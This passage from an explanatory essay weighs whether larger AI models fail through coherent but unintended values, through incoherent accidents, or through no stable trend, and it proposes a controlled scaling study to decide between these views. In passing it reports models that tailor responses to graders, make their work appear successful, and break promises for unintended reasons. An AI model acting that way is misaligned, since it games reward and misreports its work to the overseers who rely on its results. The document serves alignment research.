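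Successive generations of models may resemble each other for reasons other than scaling. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. If so, an existing model would be a useful guide to its successor for as long as that influence lasts. A developer could end the resemblance by changing the training data, even if the model's size stayed the same.

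### Values, accidents or neither

Researchers disagree about what larger models are most likely to do wrong. On one view, models become more coherent as they grow, so the main danger is what they consistently prefer. The usual evidence is *Utility Engineering*, where more capable models gave firmer and more orderly answers to forced choices. The late o3 checkpoint also fits this view, because its decision to keep or break a promise depended heavily on one consideration, which was not the one its developers intended. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly suggests that much of the misbehaviour of released models comes from a fairly general tendency to make their work appear successful, possibly at the expense of other objectives.

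However, firm answers to a questionnaire don't show that a model has a stable goal. Models that choose decisively between outcomes do not reliably act on those choices in other tasks, and adding a few details to a scenario can reverse decisive moral choices. Højmark and colleagues themselves treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation. A model might reason about graders in coding tasks but hardly ever in ordinary conversation, and predicting its behaviour from a single set of values would then fail.

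Others expect accidents to be the main danger. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, and larger models will presumably work on longer tasks. A system that fails differently each time is hard to certify, because testers can't list its failures in advance. It is also less likely to pursue a harmful plan through many steps, so monitoring it, limiting what it can do and making its actions easy to undo would deserve more attention than its values.

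But a weak preference can have large effects even when a model is inconsistent. If an agent makes 1,000 independent choices with a 60% chance of picking the wrong option each time, it will make about 200 more wrong choices than right ones, with a standard deviation of about 31. The expected excess grows in proportion to the number of choices, while random variation grows only with its square root. Where small actions add up, such as in recommendations to many users, an unreliable model can still shift outcomes steadily in one direction. Larger models were also less variable in absolute terms on the hardest questions that Graham and colleagues reanalysed.

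A more sceptical view is that neither trend is stable enough to project. Grammatical margins rise for some rules and stay flat for others, calibration depends on post-training, and the o3 result did not appear in Olmo 3. Projection is also difficult because people disagree about how aligned today's models are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current models pretty well aligned, whereas the Redwood Research post takes the opposite view in its title.

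Developers who are sceptical of extrapolation still need a forecast, because they have to choose safeguards before a new model exists. If they refuse to extrapolate, they may end up assuming that the next model will behave like the last one, which is also a forecast. Some mechanisms support conditional predictions. For instance, if reward training favours a trait only in models that can use it to get more reward, a developer can look for the size at which tailoring a response to the grader starts to increase reward.

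For now, the sceptical view of the effect of size has the most support, because none of the alignment studies here varied the number of parameters over a wide range while holding post-training fixed. There is stronger evidence that reward training can produce unintended but consistent preferences, because Højmark and colleagues changed what a model had learned about its grader and measured the effect.

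### A study that could decide

A decisive study would have to vary size and reward training separately. A developer could train one family of models at seven sizes, from 100 million to 100 billion parameters, with the same mixture of text and settings tuned for each size. The smaller models would take little enough compute to train several times with different random seeds. At every size, the developer would keep the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses from a single teacher, and two versions given the same kind of reward training, one a small amount and the other a large amount.

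They would then track a fixed set of rules across all these models. Some rules would have no exceptions in the training text, some would have exceptions at a known rate, and some would never appear. Planting artificial rules, as Huang and colleagues did in their OLMo models, would give exact frequencies. The behavioural rules would include keeping a promise and staying within an assigned task.

For short choices, the researchers would record the signed log-odds for every item, with the options in both orders and in several wordings, and publish the lowest margins as well as the average. For long tasks, they would run each model many times and sort violations by kind to see whether a model repeats the same kind. They would also repeat the contrasting-documents test and give every model the same amount of opposing fine-tuning. This fine-tuning test would use a neutral behaviour as a control,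 which Ji and colleagues lacked.

Before training the largest model, they would write down their predictions for it. The views would then have to commit themselves:

| | Coherent values | Accidents | No stable trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between attempts on long tasks | falls with size | stays high or rises | changes direction with the rule or recipe |
| Violations by the largest model | mostly the same kind in different wordings | mostly different kinds | no pattern that smaller models predicted |
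| Forecast for the largest model | beats assuming no change | beats assuming no change | does no better than assuming no change |

The effect of scale could depend on how much reward training a model has had. If only the heavily trained models became more consistent as they grew, forecasts based on parameter count alone would be wrong, but forecasts that also included the amount of reward training might succeed.

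Training the whole family would be expensive, and its largest member would still be smaller than the leading models. Developers could collect some of the same evidence at little extra cost by applying the last step to their own releases. They already train smaller trial versions before a large run, and could use them to predict the new model's margins and violation rates. They could give these predictions to an outside evaluator before the large run begins and publish the prediction errors afterwards.
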